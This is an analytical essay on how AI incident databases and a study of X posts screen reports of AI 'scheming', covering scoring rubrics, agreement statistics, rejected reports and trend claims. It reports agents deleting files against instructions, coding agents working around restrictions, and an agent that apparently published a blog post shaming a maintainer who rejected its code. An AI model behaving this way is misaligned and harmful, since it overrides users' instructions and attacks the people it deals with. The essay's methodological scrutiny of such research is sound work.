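The scale combines how believable a report is with how serious the behaviour was. A well-documented but trivial incident can't score above 6, and a report may score 5 either because the behaviour was minor or because the evidence was doubtful. Someone deciding whom to contact for more evidence would want to know which. Medicines assessors avoid this problem by grading the link between drug and reaction separately from how bad the reaction was. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also asked for a separate harm score, but they used the scheming score to decide what to count.

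The total also depends heavily on the cut-off, because 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5. A minimum score of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a minimum of 7 would have left 30. According to the scoring instructions, scores of 7 to 9 are the ones that should reliably indicate trends over time, but the researchers measured their main trend using incidents that scored 5 or higher.

### Four safeguards against inauthentic reports

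Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified four ways in which a post could mislead them and wrote instructions to the scoring model for each:

- For faked transcripts, the model was to filter out promotions, scams, memes and jokes, and to judge whether the evidence was plausible.
- For false or exaggerated claims, it was to lower the score if the context was unclear or the user had probably misread the behaviour.
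- For ordinary errors that look like scheming, it was to default to the ordinary error.
- For experiments and safety tests, it was to flag the post so that the researchers could leave it out of the count.

All four safeguards rely on a model's reading of the post. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents, but they suggest contacting the poster only as a further step for data users who need more certainty. Their instructions should catch jokes and careless fakes, though a careful faker would write a complete, plausible transcript, which would score well on the rubric. The researchers prefer shared chat links because users can't doctor them, but much of what agents do happens outside chat windows and appears only in screenshots.

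The model was instructed to reject posts whose authors appeared to be in a "paranoid/conspiratorial frame of mind", which could exclude people who are reporting real harm. This rule probably eliminates many false reports, but the researchers also list reinforcing paranoid delusions among the harms that chatbots may cause, and someone with such delusions is likely to sound paranoid. Their case might then be counted only if somebody else reported it, as the Utah mother did when she complained to the FTC about her son's conversations. Although a paranoid tone is a reason to doubt a post, it is a poor reason to discard a transcript that shows what the chatbot wrote.

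### How well the model agreed with people

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, including examples of each behaviour and posts that showed none. The researchers averaged the two ratings, or had the experts discuss the post if their ratings were more than two points apart. Nine language models then each scored every post three times.

The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

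kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts reached 0.70, so their weighted disagreement was 30% of what chance would have produced. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models. It was also the most consistent when it scored the same post again.

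This doesn't show that the model was better than an expert. The average of two people's ratings is less noisy than one person's ratings, so a third expert might also have agreed better with the consensus than the first two agreed with each other. The researchers also picked the best of nine models using the same 52 posts, which tends to overstate how well the chosen model performs.

Kappa is also a poor measure of agreement on the decision that mattered most, which was whether a post became an incident. If the model gives a post 5 and the experts give it 4, kappa counts this as a very small disagreement, even though the one-point difference determines that decision.

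The sample of 52 test posts was too small to show how many of the 895 accepted posts were false acceptances. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to only 0.2% of the about 182,500 posts that deserved less, it would have accepted 365 posts by mistake, or about two in every five it accepted. Even if all 52 test posts had deserved low scores and the model had scored every one correctly, its true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 5%. The best check would have been for experts to reread a random sample of the accepted posts.

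MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a smaller test of language models that classify incidents. Two reviewers independently classified 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act and only 0.31 for severity of harm. Four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers' consensus on risk level less than chance would predict. After the researchers rewrote the models' instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the two reviewers on all five taxonomies. But the researchers tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to improve them. They plan to hold back other incidents for later checks.

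The 0.31 and the 0.70 can't be compared directly, because experts agree more easily on a sample that includes both obvious nonsense and striking cases. The MIT result still suggests that matching human reviewers may be a low standard when the reviewers disagree so much. But it is weak evidence about screening, because editors had already admitted all 10 incidents.

### The posts that were discarded

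Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't report how many real cases each step discarded. Pre-screening removed about 3.2 million posts. If only one in 10,000 of those described a real case, the cheap model discarded about 320 real cases, more than a third as many as the researchers eventually accepted. Someone would have to reread about 30,000 rejected posts to have a 95% chance of finding even one of them. The test with 52 posts covered only the scoring, so it doesn't show how many real cases pre-screening missed.

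Checking the scoring model's rejections would take much less work, because most of the posts it wrongly rejected probably scored just below the cut-off. A reviewer could read a few hundred posts that scored 3 or 4 and estimate how many deserved a 5. The researchers don't report how many posts received each of these scores.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues could also have taken incidents that appeared in the press during those five months and began as posts on X, then counted how many their pipeline had found. This would give a rough idea of how much the pipeline missed, although it would probably do better on famous cases than on obscure ones. They did the reverse, checking how many of their own incidents were in the AI Incident Database, and found only a small fraction there.

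They believe the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, because many users never post and some work under confidentiality rules. This is probably right, but it doesn't make the 698 incidents any more reliable, since a collection can leave out most real cases and still contain many false ones.

### Did the agents get worse?

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed pre-screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The share of pre-screened posts that scored at least 5 roughly tripled, whereas it should have stayed about the same if people had simply been complaining more about AI.

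The increase is much too large to be chance. The researchers' regression estimates growth of about 47% a month, or about 27% a month after allowing for the volume of posts. But the volume of posts measures how much people talk about AI, and the use of agents could have grown much faster. If an agent misbehaves in one session out of 10,000 and the number of sessions grows fivefold, incidents would also grow fivefold, even though the agents had not changed. Posts could grow far less over the same period if many of them are jokes or complaints about ordinary chatbots.

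Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use of agents and changes in reporting among the possible causes of the increase, alongside a greater tendency to scheme. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the study, and Yue's post appeared in its last month. The 112 posts about it count only once, but the publicity may have encouraged others to share screenshots they would otherwise have kept private. The figures are good evidence that people posted many more well-documented complaints about agents, but much weaker evidence that the average agent became more likely to misbehave.

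More recent counts have the same problem. According to 新浪网's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July. The Russian news report *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026) notes that these figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to report problems. It also says that, according to the centre, June and July had the highest rates it had observed. That is hard to reconcile with the 319 incidents found in the 32 days to 12 March, so the counting method has probably changed. Combining the two series would therefore show incidents falling by half by June and then recovering, when those changes might not be real.

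The OECD's monitor also has an entry about the July total, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A reader who counted this entry alongside the observatory's own incidents would count the same posts twice.

### What critics have said

Bordoloi, a columnist for Sify, objects to the word "scheming" because it implies intention. He thinks an agent that deletes files may have misunderstood an instruction or lost track of the context. Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly agree, writing that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred", and that the most severe harms they found could have been failures of ability. The headline figure of 698 is therefore easy to misread. It counts reports of behaviour that resembles scheming or might lead to it, and many of them involve no concealment.

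Bordoloi's statistical argument is weaker. He divides the 698 incidents by the 183,420 posts, gets about 0.39%, and concludes that AI systems show no scheming the other 99.61% of the time. But the posts are what remained of a keyword search after a model filtered it, not a sample of what AI systems do, and the percentage would change with different keywords. He is right that a random sample of ordinary conversations would better measure how often scheming occurs. The 100 users he proposes would probably be too few to reveal something rare, though, and outsiders would need the users' permission or the developer's help to read the conversations.

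Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues had made a related criticism of laboratory research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared studies of scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, which failed because of researchers' bias, a lack of rigour and unclear standards of evidence. They concluded that the scheming research did not justify strong claims either way. Posts from ordinary users avoid one weakness of the laboratory studies, because nobody designed the situation to provoke the behaviour, but someone still has to decide what would count as evidence of scheming. The rubric is an attempt to define this, but a model must still judge whether a mundane explanation is less plausible than scheming.

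### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The only incident to score 8 shows how hard that judgement can be even when the post is good. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026) recounts that the profile had signs of OpenClaw, the software behind Yue's agent, and that the change was clearly machine-written. Shambaugh closed the request because the project accepted contributions only from people.

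The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of insecurity and of trying to "protect his little fiefdom", according to a copy kept by the AI Incident Database. Shambaugh then published his own version of events, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, in which he called the attack a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". He claimed that an agent whose owner was unknown had written and published the post autonomously to shame him into accepting the code.

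His report, like many of the complaints about Claude, combined an observation with an explanation. Anyone could see that the blog post followed the rejection, but outsiders couldn't tell who had decided to write it. A person might have written it while posing as an agent, or the agent might have written it on its operator's orders.

There were good reasons to consider both possibilities. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that a great deal of human activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had been passed off as impressive AI behaviour. Bordoloi suggested that the operator might have told the agent to succeed by any means necessary, or might have approved the attack. Press coverage didn't settle the matter either. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, wrote only that a bot had "apparently" published the post. Ars Technica withdrew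 its article about the case because it attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh, which an AI tool had apparently generated.

The operator later came forward and shared the agent's system prompt, the instructions that shape its behavior. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the prompt was not explicitly designed to produce this kind of attack. They conclude that strategic misalignment, rather than malicious prompting, appears to explain it.

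The disclosure makes Shambaugh's account more likely, because someone who had ordered the attack could have stayed anonymous and silent, and the prompt is evidence that there was an agent. But a system prompt doesn't show what else the operator typed that day, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to publish only the harmless part. The disclosure rules out an explicit order in the standing instructions, but ruling out a separate order would require a complete session log from a company that hosted the agent or its model.

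The editors of the AI Incident Database could admit the case without knowing whether the operator told the agent to write the post, because the harm to Shambaugh would count either way. The title of *Incident 1373* states that the agent "allegedly" published the post. The description still states that nobody had identified the operator or the underlying model, although the attached reports include Shambaugh's post about the operator coming forward. For research on scheming, however, it matters whether a person gave the order. If so, this was a case of harassment with an AI tool, and the study's highest-scoring incident would be a false acceptance.

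### What software teams learned about rejected reports

Software teams have screened reports from strangers for decades, and researchers have rechecked some of their decisions. For *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), Herzig, Just and Zeller read 7,401 issue reports from five open-source Java projects and found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were something else, such as feature requests or documentation changes. The people who filed them had usually noticed something real but mislabeled it, so a screener who relied on the label alone would misjudge about a third of the reports filed as bugs.

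Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014) came closer to measuring false dismissal in *Works for Me!* They collected about 32,000 reports from one company and five open-source projects that developers had marked as impossible to reproduce. These made up 17% of all bug reports on average and stayed active about three months longer than other reports. The most common explanation, which applied to 45% of a random sample of 1,643, was a connection with another bug. Fixing that bug could make the reported failure disappear before anyone reproduced it.

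The study also examined 120 irreproducible reports that developers later marked as fixed, and found that developers had actually reproduced and fixed the fault in 66% of them. "Works for me" was therefore sometimes a premature verdict, even for conventional software, which gives much the same result each time. The verdict should carry even less weight for a language model, whose output can vary more between runs. The 66% figure doesn't apply to all irreproducible reports, because most are never marked as fixed.

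Neither study dealt with reports that take almost no effort to write. In 2025, maintainers of open-source software complained that people were using language models to produce long, confident and false security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, described the effect on his project in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The project's bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019 and paid out more than $100,000. The share of submissions that proved genuine fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025. Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to submit bad reports.

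If checking a report takes two hours, finding one real flaw takes about 13 hours when 15% of reports are genuine and 40 hours when 5% are. Genuine reports are still as valuable, but a small team may no longer have time to find them. Fluent writing and technical detail also become weaker evidence that a report is genuine once anyone can generate them, so maintainers have to rely more on evidence that is harder to fake, such as a working demonstration of the flaw.

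Ending a bounty discourages some good reporters as well as bad ones, although people who care about the software can still report flaws without payment. Rejecting everything written with AI would take even less effort, but would also discard useful work. In autumn 2025, Stenberg praised a long list of possible faults that a researcher, Joshua Rogers, had found in curl with AI-assisted tools, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result.

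## What early rejection does to the incident databases

Daniel Stenberg could tell how few of curl's security reports were genuine because he knew how many the project had received and how many proved true. People who use an AI incident database can read the records its editors accepted, but they seldom know how many reports the editors received, and a rejected report usually leaves no public trace. Users therefore can't see which kinds of failure are missing or estimate how often any kind occurs.

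### Equal failures, unequal counts

Suppose that in one year driverless cars have 1,000 collisions, and email agents delete messages against instructions 1,000 times. People report 60% of the collisions, and editors admit 90% of those reports. Deletions in private inboxes attract less attention, so people report only 10% of them. Editors often have only a screenshot as evidence, and admit 20% of these reports.

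| | Collisions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports | 600 | 100 |
| Records in the database | 540 | 20 |

Someone who counts the records will find 27 collisions for every deletion, although the two failures are equally common. The number of records is:

records = failures × share that people report × share of reports that editors admit

People are 6 times as likely to report a collision, and editors are 4.5 times as likely to accept the report, so a collision is 27 times as likely to enter the database.

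Now suppose the editors relax their rule on screenshots and admit 60% of the reports about deletions. The next year they add 60 records instead of 20. A newspaper could truthfully say that recorded deletions had tripled, even though the agents are no worse than before.

If the editors had published how many reports they rejected (60 about collisions and 80 about deletions), a reader could add these back and get 600 collision reports and 100 deletion reports, which would lower the ratio from 27 to 6. The rest of the gap comes from people who never reported anything, so no record of the editors' decisions can correct for it.

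Rejection can also discourage later reports. If half the people who would have reported a deletion stay silent because they hear that such reports are rejected, the database will gain 10 records instead of 20, and email agents will seem to have improved. A reader who believed they had would be committing what Westrum called the fallacy of complete reporting.

### The backlog of 2022

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog in the AI Incident Database's review queue two years after the database launched. By then the editors had indexed more than 2,000 reports about some 300 incidents. The backlogged reports did not meet the database's definition of an incident, which required an event in which harm or near harm had occurred.

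In a blog post about the paper, McGregor and colleagues give three examples of news stories that did not fit. One described an AI "prosecutor" in China that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy, but nobody had yet come to harm. Another warned about deepfakes in online relationships without describing a specific case. The third reported that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had exploited.

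The hardest case involved at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors held these reports, keeping them out of the database's count of incidents, until someone could point to a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. Such an error would be difficult to document, because a person who is wrongly stopped may never learn that software was the reason. The editors could instead have decided that the system's existence already affected Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But as McGregor and colleagues point out, removing the cameras might not end the harm done by the human guards, so the case could still have failed the requirement that the incident would not have happened without AI.

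The editors created the "issue" category to keep such reports without deciding that harm had occurred. They took the idea from computer security, where people record software weaknesses separately from the attacks that use them. They also hoped the category would encourage companies to be open. If a law penalised companies for failing to disclose incidents, a company could file an issue first and settle the classification later.

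AIAAIC has a similar category, called "issues". Its repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Without the issues category, AIAAIC would have had to leave out 29% of these entries or classify them as incidents.

The editors of the AI Incident Database introduced "variants" to deal with repetition. Recording every misidentification at a checkpoint as a separate incident would soon have taken all their time, so they planned to attach repeats to the first one. This saves work and keeps a record of each event, but a researcher who counts only incidents could count a thousand misidentifications as one, because the other 999 would be recorded as variants.

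The 2022 paper is good evidence that the editors' criteria kept out whole types of report. But it doesn't give the size of the backlog or the number of reports the editors had already rejected outright, so nobody can use it to correct the counts. The new category also depends on how people describe what they saw. McGregor and colleagues explain that whether a report is classed as an incident or an issue usually depends on whether someone alleges that the stricter definition applies. Reports from two people with the same experience could end up in different categories because only one of them knew to allege a harm.

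### Whose failures get recorded

The records that editors do admit cover countries and sectors unevenly. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database in May 2024. In AIAAIC, 46.9% of the 905 entries concerned the United States, 6.5% the United Kingdom, 5.9% China and 2.3% India. Media, entertainment, sport and the arts made up 21.3% of the entries, more than twice the share of any other sector. Agarwal and Nene found that critical infrastructure, such as telecoms and electricity supply, was underrepresented.

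The AI Incident Database had no fields for country or sector, but Tesla, Facebook and Google appeared most often as users of the failed systems. Four named people had submitted nearly half of its 657 incidents. The most common sources were British and American publications, with The Guardian first.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found much the same in a later copy of the AI Incident Database with 962 incidents. Large technology companies had developed or deployed the AI system in 35% of these incidents, and almost all the media reports were in English. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues suspect that this cluster may reflect the efforts of a small team of database editors, who had submitted many of the reports.

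These figures don't prove that the databases are distorted. American companies make many of the most widely used AI products, so they should appear often, but nobody knows what share of the world's AI failures happens in the United States. If the true share were 30%, AIAAIC would overstate it by about half, and if it were 60%, AIAAIC would understate it.

Comparing databases doesn't show how many incidents they all missed, because they depend on the same news. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of hidden cases by comparing two independent lists. Suppose one list has 200 cases and another has 100, and 50 cases are on both. The first list contains half of the second, so it probably contains about half of all cases, for an estimated total of 400. But if the people who compiled the lists read the same newspapers, the overlap might be 80, and the same calculation would give only 250.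 In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) warn that their own catalogue of failures and security flaws in AI agents has this problem. Its sources overlap and are not a random sample, so the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases built from news reports under-represent scheming in particular. Journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional or deadly, and a report of a coding agent quietly working around a restriction is usually none of these. The argument is plausible, but they call it "reasonable to assume" and do not measure it. They did find that few of the incidents in their study of X posts were in the AI Incident Database. This could be because nobody submitted the posts, editors rejected them, or many of them described no harm.

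### Rejected, or never reported?

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of filters:

1. The harm occurs and someone could detect it.
2. Someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's scope.

Editors decide only the last of these steps, though they also influence the fifth when they choose what to search for. The biases at each step multiply. In one example from Mengesha and colleagues, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. The harm to each person is small, nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the company eventually replaces the model. The case never reaches an editor, so even a very generous admission policy would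 not have got it into a database.

None of these studies isolates the effect of rejection by editors. Their figures on countries, companies and sectors describe what remained after all six filters. Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions and recorded 1,460 incidents. These totals don't give an admission rate, because most submissions are news articles and several articles can belong to one incident.

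To measure rejection, a researcher would need a list of submissions with the decision on each. Without one, she could submit well-documented cases that differed in country, language or type of failure, and see which ones the editors admitted. Agarwal and Nene submitted one incident to each database to learn how the procedure worked, but a fair test would need many more. The editors would also have to agree to the test, which would otherwise waste the time of people who are mostly trying to help.

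### Omissions that later studies inherit

Many researchers start from these databases instead of collecting their own cases. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, takes records from the AI Incident Database and adds new labels for cause, type of risk and severity. These labels don't restore missing cases. Even if MIT's reviewers classified all 560 records in the worked example perfectly, they would still have 27 collisions for every deletion. If charts from the tracker and the database show the same pattern, they are therefore one piece of evidence.

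Researchers can also omit reports. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, built a tool that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report, so that editors don't have to search by hand. They first removed all the issues from their data, because an issue cannot be linked to a past event. That was sensible for their purpose, but it again excluded the reports for which the editors had created the issue category in 2022.

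Their tool was also trained only on reports that editors had admitted and linked to an incident. It ranks existing incidents even when the new report describes something that has never happened before. An editor who trusted the first suggestion too much could file a new kind of failure under an old incident, and it would not be counted separately.

Allmendinger and colleagues show how omissions from the databases can affect findings on other subjects. For 1,901 AI incidents, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk to American investors, either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

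Both percentages cover only incidents that someone reported and a database accepted. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies, and that the results might differ for companies with less coverage. The gap between 67% and 2% is so wide that it would probably remain even if the data were quite biased. The relative number of incidents in each group is much less reliable, because editors often classify diffuse harms as issues rather than incidents, or leave them out.

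### The case for strict admission

So far every report in the worked example has been true. Suppose there are also 400 false reports of agents deleting messages, from people who misread a screen, forgot an instruction they had given, or were joking. Strict editors admit 20% of the true reports and 2% of the false ones. Lenient editors ask for less evidence, so they admit 60% of the true reports but also 40% of the false ones.

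| Policy | True records | False records | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Lenient | 60 | 160 | 27% |

The lenient editors have three times as many real cases as the strict editors, but a record picked at random from the lenient collection is probably false. The strict collection might well be more useful for studying how agents fail.

Admitting reports too loosely can also make a count misleading, even when every entry is true. Mengesha and colleagues searched for harmful chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm and found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. But the number of cases they estimated these entries covered rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two broad entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and one about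 harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The total would have been far less misleading if the editors had left these two entries out.

Duplicates were a bigger problem in the OECD's monitor. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries there for 2025, and three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

Editors who merge records too eagerly can lose incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language model to keep records apart when in doubt, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident." This is good advice if someone will check for duplicates later, but a reader who only counts the entries would prefer the model to merge doubtful records, since duplicates inflate the count.

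The strongest reason for strict screening is that a false record harms the people and companies it names. The AI Incident Database releases weekly copies of its data, so an error can remain in other people's files after the editors have corrected it. Studies that rely on the database will inherit its false accusations as well as its omissions. A large company can publish a rebuttal that journalists will read, but a small firm or a private person may not be able to.

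### Keeping a trace of what was turned away

Editors can put a doubtful report in a holding category instead of publishing it as an incident or losing it. The "issue" category in the AI Incident Database only partly serves this purpose. A poorly documented report that an agent deleted someone's files, for example, doesn't really fit there because it alleges a harm that has already happened.

Kumar and colleagues handle such reports more directly. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing incident databases, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records. They require each record to have a retrieved source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. At the time of the study, they kept another 52 leads without such a source in a separate "quarantine" and left them out of all statistics. If a source turns up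 later, they won't have to find the lead again.

They also preserve every decision to merge two candidates, so other researchers can check how they reached 487. This record is close to a rejection log, but it is incomplete. Since 602 minus 115 is 487, the candidates can't include any that the team rejected as outside its scope. A fuller log would list each rejected report's date, language, type of failure and reason for rejection. Leaving out the names of the accused would avoid most of the harm from false reports. The AI Incident Database already links to its submission queue from its website, and a list of refusals would be a natural addition.

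Confidence labels let readers apply their own standard of evidence. Kumar and colleagues rate 457 of their records as high confidence and 30 as medium. They gave most of the medium ratings because the original source was unavailable. In 336 records a generative AI system had itself acted, and 24% of these involved real harm. Counting only high-confidence records lowers the share to 22%, so this result hardly depends on the weaker evidence. The labels describe how well a source supports a record, not whether anyone has reproduced the failure.

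The same registry shows how much one contributor can matter. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the 24% without the 75 records that came first from embracethered.com, a security blog. None of those records involved real harm, so the share rose to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it was 40%. They conclude that the registry can show which kinds of failure people have disclosed, but not how often agents fail.

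### Estimating frequency without counting records

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate trends that depends less on the databases. It is called SORT, after the four parts of the question an analyst has to define: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted, and the timeframe. The analyst then separately estimates the harm and the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur.

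The paper's main example estimates the number of conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The estimate combines OpenAI's published figures on such conversations with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
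| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful replies per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 |

The estimated number of harmful replies rose by about two-thirds, whereas the entries alone suggest that the problem became six times worse. According to the estimates, each conversation also became safer. The framework calls this combination "mitigating", although there were an extra 1.6 million harmful replies. Mengesha and colleagues give the classification a probability of only 59%, after allowing for errors in their estimates. They also had to assume that OpenAI's figures held for other companies' chatbots, which may be least true of the companion apps popular with teenagers.

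One argument is that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. If editors admit 20% of reports in both years, twice as many reports will produce twice as many records. The comparison fails when the rules change, as when the editors in the worked example went from admitting 20% of reports to admitting 60%. The AI Incident Database adopted its new editorial guide in October 2026, so anyone who uses its records to compare 2026 with 2027 should check whether editors would have admitted the same cases in both years.

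For some harms, no other source can replace the missing reports. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce how often they try and people seldom report attempts that fail. Their framework lets an analyst record that the evidence is too poor for an answer, which is better than assuming that there were few failures because there are few records.

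Aviation safety reports have the same limitation. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others who see something unsafe. They have an incentive to report, because doing so within 10 days gives them limited immunity from penalties. Even so, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns that the reports cover only a portion of similar events and should not generally be used to determine "distributions or trends". Staff don't investigate most reports, and the details can be wrong. Even senior pilots, for example, often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. The FAA still considers the reports very effective for finding hazards.

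NASA can accept unverified reports partly because staff remove all identifying information before adding them to the database, so a false report does little harm to any particular person. Until 1995 they even removed the make and model of the aircraft. AI databases can't easily remove such details, because many of their users want to know which company's system failed. But they could include a warning like NASA's. NASA publishes reports in sets of fifty on a single topic and puts a note on the limits of the data at the front of each set, so readers see it before they start counting reports.
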